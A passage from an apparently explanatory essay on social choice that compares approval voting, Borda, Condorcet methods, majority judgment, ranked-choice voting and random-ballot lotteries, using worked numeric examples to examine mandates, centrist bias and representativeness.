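The example is very fragile, because two of A's admirers could reverse the result by leaving B unmarked. All of them would have reason to do so once they knew that C had no chance. The example works only if nearly 10,000 people approve B to guard against C, whom one person supports. Still, it shows that an approval count can't distinguish a town where voters love B from one where they would merely put up with B.

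The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had made a similar complaint about the Borda count in the early nineteenth century. He thought it favoured "candidates of mediocre merit", because voters would rank their favourite's strongest rivals last. Suppose 99 voters form three equal camps, each with its own strong candidate, and everyone thinks a fourth candidate, M, is the worst. If each camp ranks M second to hurt its rivals, M gets two points from every voter and wins with 198, since no strong candidate can get more than 165.

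A Condorcet method would also elect M, since 66 of the 99 ballots rank M above any given rival. Ranked-choice voting would eliminate M immediately because M has no first choices. This example is a better argument for core support than the one about leadership, because voters can be insincere about their second choices, and a candidate who wins on second places alone may be someone nobody wanted even as a compromise.

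### Does majority judgment ignore half the voters?

Approval voting can also elect a candidate whom most voters didn't approve, as it did with Hollande in the French trial of 2012. Balinski and Laraki designed majority judgment partly to let voters grade candidates instead of only approving them or not. The winner's median grade is one measure of a mandate, because at least half the voters gave the winner that grade or a higher one.

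Laslier (2018) argues in *The strange “Majority Judgment”* that the median is a poor guide to what a majority wants. Suppose 50 voters give candidate A a grade of 20 and candidate B an 11, another 50 give A a 9 and B a 0, and one voter gives A a 9 and B a 10. B wins with a median of 10 to A's 9, although 100 of the 101 voters prefer A.

Laslier also uses an example by Warren Smith, loosely based on the American presidential election of 2000.

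| Share of voters | Gore | Nader | Bush |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 per cent | 20 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 per cent | 4 | 20 | 0 |
| 48 per cent | 2 | 0 | 20 |
| Median grade | 4 | 6 | 0 |

Ralph Nader wins with 3 per cent of first choices, and he isn't a compromise in the Condorcet sense either, because 97 per cent of voters prefer Al Gore to him. According to Laslier, the candidate with the best median is the one who satisfies whichever half of the electorate is easiest to satisfy. The other half's grades make no difference as long as they stay below the median.

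Balinski (2018), in *Réponse à des Critiques du Jugement Majoritaire*, calls these toy examples. Real grades are spread over the whole scale, and he reports that he has never seen such a gap in the middle of a candidate's grades in any trial with a hundred or more voters. He denies that anyone is ignored, since each new ballot moves the middle. One could equally describe the median as the highest grade left after setting aside the top half, and by Laslier's reasoning everyone would then be ignored.

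That answer works better for the two examples above than for another of Laslier's, in which voters are spread without gaps along a line from 0 to 1 and give closer candidates higher grades. The left half has 49 per cent of the voters and the right half has 51 per cent, spread evenly within each half. The median voter is at about 0.51, but the candidate with the best median grade is at about 0.75, in the middle of the right half.

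Balinski dismisses the left-right line as too simple, but he also defends the result. If voters are spread evenly along the line, every position from 0.25 to 0.75 earns the same median grade. Balinski thinks it is healthy for democracy that candidates can compete from anywhere in that range instead of crowding into the centre. The drawback, as Laslier's example shows, is that a shift of one voter in a hundred can move the best position from the centre to the edge of the range.

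Balinski also attacks the Condorcet principle itself, with a larger version of the five-voter example in which the candidate with the better grades loses a two-way vote. In a poll before the 2012 election, Hollande had better grades than Sarkozy. Balinski shows that the same grades could have come from an electorate in which 60 per cent preferred Sarkozy, mostly by a single grade, and 26 per cent preferred Hollande, mostly by several. Both Balinski and Laslier use invented ballots to show that the other's idea of a majority can give an odd winner.

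### A Condorcet winner with 5 per cent of first choices

The dispute between core support and broad acceptance is sharpest when a Condorcet winner has hardly any first choices.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | Left | Centre | Right |
| 47 | Right | Centre | Left |
| 3 | Centre | Left | Right |
| 2 | Centre | Right | Left |

Centre beats Left by 52 to 48 and Right by 53 to 47. Plurality voting elects Left, and so does ranked-choice voting, by 51 to 49 in the final round.

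Defenders of Condorcet methods would say that Centre has the only kind of majority support that matters when voters must choose one person. A majority of 52 voters prefer Centre to Left. Although 95 voters would rather have somebody other than Centre, they disagree about whom, and a majority would oppose replacing Centre with either rival.

Defenders of core support can answer that these majorities are made up of mostly different people. Right's 47 supporters provide most of Centre's votes against Left, and Left's 48 provide most of its votes against Right. Both groups may back Centre only to keep the other side out, without caring about its programme. If they rate Centre below about 4.7 on a scale where their favourite gets 10 and their last choice gets 0, Left also gives voters more total satisfaction than Centre does.

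But ranked-choice winners also rely on voters who preferred someone else. Left's majority of 51 includes three people who preferred Centre, just as Peltola's majority in Alaska included supporters of Begich. If second choices can help create a mandate, a mandate can't depend on core support alone. The two sides then disagree about whose second choices should count.

How strong a mandate looks also depends on which figures officials announce. Centre would win a run-off against Left with 52 per cent and could claim a majority like any other winner, but a table of first choices would show Centre with 5 per cent and make the win look accidental. Few public elections have used a Condorcet method, so there is little experience of how such a winner would govern. Core support doesn't guarantee public acceptance either. Burlington repealed ranked-choice voting after an election in which the Condorcet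 winner came third.

The extreme case is also less likely than it looks, at least where voters may leave candidates unranked. For Centre to beat Left, 44 of Right's 47 supporters must rank Centre. In Alaska, about a third of Palin's and Peltola's supporters named no second choice. At that rate, if the two outer camps were equal in size, Centre would need over 14 per cent of first choices to be the Condorcet winner. A compromise candidate who left voters completely indifferent would therefore tend to lose even under a Condorcet method. This does not apply where the law makes voters rank everyone, as in elections to Australia's House of Representatives.

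### What do first choices measure?

The argument for core support treats first choices as a sign of enthusiasm, but Balinski points out that a ranking can't distinguish a favourite the voter thinks is excellent from one who is merely the best of a mediocre field. Balinski and Laraki report in *Judge* that a third of the voters in their 2007 experiment had no single favourite. A plurality ballot would have counted each of these voters as a core supporter of one candidate.

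First choices also depend on who else is running. Begich came third with Palin in the race. If she had withdrawn and her supporters' ballots had moved to their second choices, he would have come first without any voter becoming more enthusiastic about him.

Hyman's definition solves part of this problem. If five similar centrists share 25 per cent of first choices equally, each starts with 5 per cent. As ranked-choice voting eliminates them one by one, their votes transfer, and the last of the five may end up with the full 25 per cent. This does not help a candidate like Begich, who is eliminated before his rival for the same voters.

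A candidate can therefore get 5 per cent of first choices in very different situations. If voters are spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 1 and three candidates stand at 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, the middle one gets 5 per cent only because the others are so close. Passing over that candidate does little harm, since either rival would govern in much the same way.

Suppose instead that the candidates stand at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, with nearly all the voters gathered around the two outer ones. Here 5 per cent does mean that the middle candidate has few committed supporters, and FairVote's worry about leadership is most plausible. The choice also matters most here, because a victory for either outer candidate leaves almost half the electorate with a winner at the far end of the line.

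## Is a tendency to elect centrists a bias, and what makes a winner representative?

Critics say Condorcet methods and approval voting are biased towards the centre, while reformers say plurality voting is biased against it. An election result can't be checked against a true value, as a kitchen scale's reading can, so anyone who calls a voting system biased needs a benchmark, meaning a view of who ought to win and how often.

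### Three benchmarks for bias

One benchmark is the winner's distance from the median voter. Plurality voting is biased against the centre by this measure, because its winners tend to be further from the median voter than those of ranked-choice voting or a Condorcet method. But this benchmark can't show that a system elects centrists too often, because the best winner is by definition the candidate closest to the median voter. People who worry about electing too many centrists therefore have no reason to accept the benchmark as neutral.

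Some people might prefer that, over many elections, winners' positions be distributed like voters' positions. By this standard, if a tenth of voters are on the far left, a far-left candidate should win about a tenth of the time. Plurality voting meets the standard when voters are spread evenly along the left-right line and very many candidates take random positions on it, because the winner is then equally likely to come from any point. A Condorcet method doesn't meet it, because nearly all its winners are in the middle.

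Plurality voting passes the test only because the candidates are spread in the same way as the voters. Suppose voters are evenly spread from 0 to 1, nine candidates stand at intervals of 0.05 from 0.05 to 0.45, and a tenth stands at 0.75. The tenth wins with 40 per cent of the vote because the other nine split the rest. If most candidates come from one side, plurality voting tends to elect a candidate from the other side.

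No ordinary voting system passes this test when the same people vote repeatedly on the same candidates. If the electorate in the 100-voter example voted 20 times, wins proportional to first choices would be eight for Left, seven for Right and five for Centre. Plurality voting would elect Left 20 times, ranked-choice voting Right 20 times and a Condorcet method Centre 20 times.

If the best winner is the candidate who gives voters the most total satisfaction, which method is biased depends on how much Left's and Right's supporters like Centre. When they rate Centre at 3 out of 10, Centre is the best winner and plurality voting is biased against the centre. When they rate Centre at 2, Left is the best winner and the Condorcet method errs in favour of the centre.

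### What could be wrong with always electing the centre?

According to Balinski and Laraki, many political scientists, journalists, politicians and voters think that systematically electing centrists is bad for society. The two researchers agree, arguing that a system very favourable to the centre will eventually push all candidates to the same position, while one that always eliminates centrists will split society into two blocs. They want a system between these extremes, which they think would allow a wider range of political views.

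Their evidence for majority judgment as this middle way is that Bayrou and Sarkozy each won many of the 2007 samples. But the candidates' positions were fixed in those samples, so the samples can't show where candidates would move in the long run. The prediction of convergence rests on theory, which also predicts convergence under plurality voting when only two candidates run.

Atkinson and Ganz concede that voters benefit when parties offer distinct visions. But they think American parties are now too far apart, and that some movement towards the median voter would be an improvement. They expect other forces to keep the parties from becoming identical. For example, politically active citizens hold more extreme views than other voters and pull candidates away from the centre. A reform that draws parties towards the median voter could still be a mistake in a country whose parties are already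 hard to tell apart.

Always electing the centre could also reduce variety in a parliament. Suppose a country has 100 districts, each with voters evenly spread from 0 to 1, and each elects the candidate at its median. All 100 members would stand at 0.5, and none would share the views of voters near either end. Members who did share those views would lose most votes in the assembly, but they could propose ideas and question the government on those voters' behalf. Real districts have different medians, so their members would differ too, but minorities within each district would still be left out, as they often are under plurality voting.

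Another worry is that centrists entrench the status quo. *Strategic Voting and Conservatism in Legislative Elections* (Klumpp, 2010) models one way this could happen. In the model, each district elects a Condorcet winner to an assembly. A randomly chosen member then proposes a policy, which passes if a majority of members like it at least as much as the status quo.

In an invented example with three districts, the status quo is 0 and larger numbers mean more change. The first district has elected a member at 0, who opposes all change, and the third has elected one at 10. The median voter in the second district wants a policy of 4. Whoever represents that district casts the deciding vote and accepts any policy up to twice their own position, because it is at least as close to that position as the status quo is.

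| Second district's member | Policy if the first member proposes | If the second proposes | If the third proposes | Average distance from the voter at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 2.67 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 2.33 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3.00 |

The voter at 4 does best with a member at 2, who wants only half as much change but will block the third member's more radical proposals. The district's Condorcet winner is therefore not the candidate who agrees with its median voter. Klumpp proves that when districts differ enough, members are closer to the status quo than most of their constituents are. A majority in every district can even prefer the policy that a different assembly would choose. When districts are alike, each elects its median voter and the distortion disappears.

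### Reasons to elect the centre

In *Electoral Competition into Collective Policymaking*, Bos and Judd (2026) model a similar mechanism, in which the winner of a seat affects which policies other politicians can pass. Extremists in the parties find it harder to succeed when the seat goes to a moderate than when it goes to another extremist. In the table, moving the second district's member from 4 to 2 halves the furthest change the third member can achieve. People who fear a radical government will see this as a reason to favour the centrist, while those who think the country needs radical change will see it as a drawback.

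Another argument for electing a Condorcet winner is that it leaves the fewest voters agreeing on a replacement. In the 100-voter example, at most 40 voters would prefer the same rival to Centre. If Left wins, 60 would prefer Centre, and if Right wins, 65 would. When voters are evenly spread on a line from 0 to 1 and the winner stands at 0.3, a rival slightly further right could attract almost 70 per cent of them. No rival can win more than half against a candidate at the median.

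The English scientist Francis Galton made this argument for the middle choice in a 1907 letter about juries and committees, which Balinski and Laraki quote. Suppose five jurors think a plaintiff should receive £1,000, £2,000, £3,000, £4,000 and £90,000. The average is £20,000, which four of the five consider far too high. Galton objected that averages give "cranks" power in proportion to their crankiness. The middle sum is £3,000, and a majority would consider any other sum too high or too low. The argument is strong when the decision is a single number, but it applies less clearly to politicians, who take positions on many issues.

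Centrist winners might also spare a country from large swings in policy. If two parties at 0.25 and 0.75 take equal turns in office, a voter at 0.1 is on average 0.4 from the government, the same distance as from a permanent government at 0.5. A voter at 0.5 is always 0.25 from the government under alternation, but agrees completely with the permanent one. If dissatisfaction is proportional to distance, nobody does better under alternation and everyone between the two parties does worse.

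If dissatisfaction grows with the square of distance, every voter is better off with a permanent centrist government than with alternation. But if it grows more slowly as distance increases, as with a square root, a voter at 0 prefers alternation, because a turn with an ally in office more than makes up for a turn with an opponent. Alternation also lets voters see both programmes tried and throw out a government that fails. The model doesn't include these benefits or the disadvantages of repeatedly reversing policy.

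Atkinson and Ganz go further and measure how representative a winner is by their closeness to the median voter. Their main reason is that a majority prefers the median voter's position to any other. They add that this position maximises total satisfaction if voters are distributed symmetrically around it and dislike a candidate to their left as much as one equally far to their right.

Those two conditions aren't enough, because the claim also needs an assumption about how dissatisfaction grows with distance from the winner. If it levels off, a winner halfway between two opposed camps can leave voters less satisfied in total than a winner from either camp, as in the earlier example. The assumption matters most in a sharply divided country.

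### Whose centre?

A candidate who is a centrist in one electorate may be a radical in another. Before the 2020 presidential election, the Center for Election Science published an approval poll of people who intended to vote in the Democratic primaries. Elizabeth Warren, whom 74 per cent said they would support, and Bernie Sanders both finished ahead of the more moderate Joe Biden. One reader, who had thought approval voting helped moderates, was surprised and wondered whether a more democratic system might lead to worse outcomes.

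The organisation replied that the middle of the Democratic electorate is not the middle of the country. Warren and Sanders, unlike Biden, backed public health insurance for everyone, which was popular among Democrats even though the media treated it as extreme. The organisation also said that media coverage can distort people's sense of what is moderate.

This reply is fair, but it makes it harder to test the claim that approval voting favours moderates. If "moderate" means whatever the voters in a given election approve of, approval voting favours moderates by definition. Testing the claim would require a separate measure of where Democratic voters stood, and a plurality result from the same people to compare with the approval result.

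The reply also has an awkward consequence for primaries. Suppose voters are evenly spread from 0 to 1, and everyone to the left of 0.5 votes in one party's primary and everyone else in the other's. If each primary elects a perfect centrist, the candidate at its own median, the general election is between candidates at 0.25 and 0.75, and voters at the national median have no candidate near them.

Politicians and commentators may use "centre" to mean something other than the median voter's position. *Moderation Is Good for Moderates* (Cato Unbound, 2019) lists policies typical of moderates in the American elite, including free trade, gradually liberalised immigration and a truce on the culture war. Its author shares many of these views, but notes that some are quite far from those of the median American voter. A candidate whom newspapers call moderate may therefore do badly under a system that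 favours the median voter's position.

Atkinson and Ganz cite a survey in which 42 per cent of Americans, and 57 per cent of independents, said they usually feel that no candidate represents their views well. These people don't necessarily want centrists, though. Morris (2026) describes a study by Blue Rose Research, which asked thousands of Americans to describe their ideal political party and used a language model to sort the answers. Few of those who called themselves moderates wanted a centrist party. Most described a party of the left or right, one focused on the cost of living, or one opposed to the political system.

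Even an accurate measure of the centre would not show that its policies are good. Sceptics point out that many voters know little about politics, so the median voter may be wrong about which policies would serve the public. Random mistakes on both sides can cancel out and leave better-informed voters to decide, but a system that follows the median voter will also follow any mistakes that most voters share. This is an objection to elections in general, and it counts against electing centrists only if the voters who would prevail under another system are better informed.

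### Moderate on average, but wrong on the issues

The models so far give each voter a single position from left to right. Researchers usually estimate these positions from people's views on many separate issues, so someone with left-wing views on half of them and right-wing views on the other half ends up in the middle. Ahler and Broockman show in *The Delegate Paradox* that a politician can match voters' average position and still disagree with them on more issues than a politician who looks extreme.

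Their example comes from the California district of the Democratic congressman Adam Schiff. A 2009 survey asked voters how they would have voted on five bills before Congress. The table shows the answers of the five respondents in the middle of the district's ideological range, along with Schiff's votes and those of an imaginary moderate. L stands for liberal and C for conservative.

| Bill | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 | Schiff | Moderate |
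|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pay | L | L | C | L | L | L | L |
| Children's health insurance | L | L | L | L | C | L | L |
| Economic stimulus | L | C | L | C | L | L | C |
| Clean energy | C | L | L | C | L | L | L |
| Obamacare | L | L | L | L | C | L | L |
| Liberal answers (per cent) | 80 | 80 | 80 | 60 | 60 | 100 | 80 |

Schiff agrees with the voters in 18 of the 25 cases and the moderate in 17, because a majority of voters took the liberal side on every bill, as Schiff did. The voters gave liberal answers 72 per cent of the time, the moderate 80 per cent and Schiff 100 per cent, which makes the moderate seem much more representative. But the moderate's percentage is closer to the voters' only because the moderate opposes the stimulus, which most of them want.

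Ahler and Broockman repeated the comparison for the whole House of Representatives, using about 240,000 survey responses from six years. They imagined members who always voted with the majority in their district. These ideal delegates would still have formed separate groups on the left and right, although the real members, especially the Republicans, were more polarised. Most hypothetical members who looked less polarised than the real ones would have agreed with their constituents less often.

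This doesn't mean that the real members represented their districts well. Democrats voted with the majority of their constituents 69 per cent of the time, but Republicans did so only 52 per cent of the time, little better than chance. The study found instead that a member's distance from voters on a left-right scale is a poor guide to how often they agree, since the two measures were only weakly related within each party in most of the years studied.

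The researchers also tested which kind of agreement people prefer. They asked Americans for their views on 27 issues and, two months later, offered them a choice between two imaginary politicians. One was close to the respondent on the left-right scale but disagreed with them on all four issues shown. The other was further away but agreed on all four. Of 132 respondents, 67 per cent chose the politician who agreed with them on the issues. The share was 71 per cent in another group who also saw where both politicians stood on the scale.

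The experiment deliberately used a stark choice. A real moderate would agree with a typical voter on some issues, so it can't show that voters would reject real moderates. It does suggest that being in the middle of the scale has little appeal in itself.

In 1976, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out a difficulty with agreement on issues. Suppose five voters care equally about three proposals.

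| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 | Proposal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Voter 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Voter 3 | No | No | Yes |
| Voters 4 and 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each proposal has the support of three of the five voters. But voters 1, 2 and 3 each oppose two of the three proposals, so they would prefer a politician who rejects all three to one who accepts all three. The politician who accepts all three sides with the majority on every issue but loses by three votes to two. The best delegate in Ahler and Broockman's sense therefore need not be the Condorcet winner.

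Their measure also gives every issue the same weight, as they acknowledge. A voter who agrees with a politician on four minor bills but disagrees about abortion or immigration may not feel well represented.

### Where the paradox applies, and to which voters

*What Would Delegates Do?* finds that the paradox depends on how evenly the district is divided. Suppose 60 per cent of voters take the liberal side on each of five issues. The average voter then gives three liberal answers, while a delegate who follows the majority on each issue gives five. In an evenly divided district, small majorities are likely to fall on the liberal side of some issues and the conservative side of others, so the delegate will look moderate too. The paradox therefore can't explain why legislators from evenly divided states and competitive House districts are so far from their voters.

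This may reconcile Ahler and Broockman's results with a claim in The Argument, an American magazine, that moderate candidates do better in elections partly because they represent their constituents more accurately. Moderation affects election results most in competitive districts, where a good delegate would look moderate. But the magazine's evidence is a correlation, so moderates may do better for other reasons.

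How well a centrist would serve moderate voters also depends on what those voters think about individual issues. In *Moderates*, Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2023) used a statistical model to sort survey respondents into three groups: those whose answers fit a left-right scale, those with genuine views that don't fit one, and those who answer more or less at random. About three-quarters of voters fell into the first group. Fowler and colleagues concluded that voters near the middle of the scale mostly hold centrist views on individual issues and are especially likely to respond to candidates' ideology and quality.

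Broockman and Lauderdale (2025), in a reply also titled *Moderates*, argue that the model was bound to find too many such people. It allows voters in the first group to be anywhere along a line, but assumes that everyone in the second shares one pattern of views. Yet some people are liberal on social issues and conservative on economic ones, and others are the reverse. In a simulation with 2,500 voters, the model put only one of these types in the second group and placed many of the other type in the first, near the middle of the scale, as if they were centrists.

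The simulation shows that the method can mislead, but not how many real moderates it misclassified. This matters for the choice of voting system because a voter who wants a modest policy on every issue will like a centrist, while one who wants much higher taxes on the rich and much less immigration may find a centrist disappointing on both issues.

Votes on laws might provide better evidence than survey answers. Twenty-three American states let citizens challenge a law by referendum, and Matsusaka (2025) compares each legislator's vote on such a law with the votes of that legislator's constituents. This comparison can show that a legislator represented constituents well on one law and badly on another, without using a left-right scale.

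### A winner who depends on preferences, not polls

In *A representative voting system*, Durand, Macé and Núñez treat the Condorcet winner as the representative winner, wherever that candidate stands politically. They criticise plurality voting because the result depends on voters' self-fulfilling beliefs about who can win, as well as on their preferences.

The three economists simulated campaigns in which voters adjusted their ballots after each of a series of polls. The Condorcet winner always won in the end under approval voting, while the winner under plurality voting depended heavily on the first polls. Approval voting still did better when only some voters were tactical and the rest voted for their favourite. They also simulated a system in which people vote against one candidate. The results never stabilised, because candidates who looked like serious contenders attracted votes against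 them, so even the worst candidate had a real chance of winning.

These results are good evidence that approval voting is representative in this sense, provided that voters follow polls and mark more than one candidate when it helps them. They don't justify the definition itself, because someone who thinks strong support should count for more than broad acceptance could accept every simulation and still reject the Condorcet winner as the representative choice.

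### Someone close to every voter

A single winner can be close to the median voter, beat every rival in a two-way vote or side with the majority on most issues, and sometimes the same candidate does all three. But when the electorate is divided, it takes an assembly with several members to be close to everyone.

In 1983 John Chamberlin and Paul Courant proposed a rule for choosing such an assembly. Each voter's representative is the elected member they rank highest. The rule elects the group of members with the highest total of Borda points, counting only the points each voter gives their own representative. With two seats, the 100-voter example gives these results.

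| Members elected | Points from Left's 40 supporters | From Right's 35 | From Centre's 25 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left and Right | 80 | 70 | 25 | 175 |
| Left and Centre | 80 | 35 | 50 | 165 |
| Centre and Right | 40 | 70 | 50 | 160 |

With two seats, the rule elects Left and Right, and 75 of the 100 voters have their first choice in the assembly. With one seat, the rule is the same as the Borda count and elects Centre, so the best single representative is the one candidate left out of the best pair.

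If voters are evenly spread along a line from 0 to 1, they are on average 0.25 from a single member at 0.5. With two members, at 0.25 and 0.75, the average distance to the nearest member halves to 0.125. With ten members all at 0.5, it is still 0.25, because adding more members at the centre doesn't bring any voter closer to one.

An assembly that represents voters well doesn't necessarily make decisions they like. Chamberlin and Courant suggested weighting each member's vote by the number of voters that member represents. Under this rule, Right represents 52 voters in the two-seat assembly and Left 48, so Right wins every vote on which they disagree, even though 65 of the 100 voters prefer Centre to Right. With three seats, no member has a majority of the weight, and Left and Right each need Centre's vote to defeat the other. The assembly then includes the full range of representatives and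 can still reach a centrist decision.

A president or mayor can't share the office in this way, so electing one means giving up the aim of putting someone close to each voter's views in office, at least for that term.

### Choosing the winner by lot

A lottery can give each group its share of victories even when there is only one post. The simplest method is to draw one ballot at random and elect that voter's first choice. In the 100-voter example, Left would have a 40 per cent chance of winning, Right 35 per cent and Centre 25 per cent. Over many elections, each would win in proportion to its first-choice votes, so this system meets the second benchmark for bias, which ordinary voting systems fail.

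When one ballot drawn at random decides the election, nobody has a reason to vote insincerely, because a ballot has no effect unless it is drawn, and then its first choice wins. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that, with three or more candidates, every other system that treats all voters alike either sometimes gives voters a reason to vote insincerely or sometimes elects a candidate whom every voter ranks below the same rival.

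The legal scholar Akhil Amar proposed in 1984 that districts could elect legislators by drawing one ballot at random. Suppose 20 per cent of voters in each of the 435 districts of the House of Representatives support a party. Under plurality voting, the party would probably win no seats. If each district drew a ballot, it would win 87 on average. Chance largely evens out across so many seats, so the party would win between about 70 and 104 in 19 elections out of 20.

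The results of random draws don't even out when electing a single president. If voters are evenly spread from 0 to 1 and everyone has a candidate who shares their position, the winner of a random draw is on average a third of the line away from a voter, compared with a quarter for a winner at the median. The average loss is modest, but any one draw could give four years of power to a candidate whom nearly everyone opposes. Organisers could exclude candidates below a minimum level of support, but small groups would then have no chance of winning.

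The case for a lottery is strongest where the same group would otherwise always lose. If 60 per cent of voters belong to one ethnic group and 40 per cent to another, and everyone votes for their own group's candidate, the larger group wins every election under plurality, ranked-choice voting and any Condorcet method. With a random ballot, the smaller group would win two elections in five. A compromise candidate whom both groups trusted might serve them better, but the smaller group can't count on one running.
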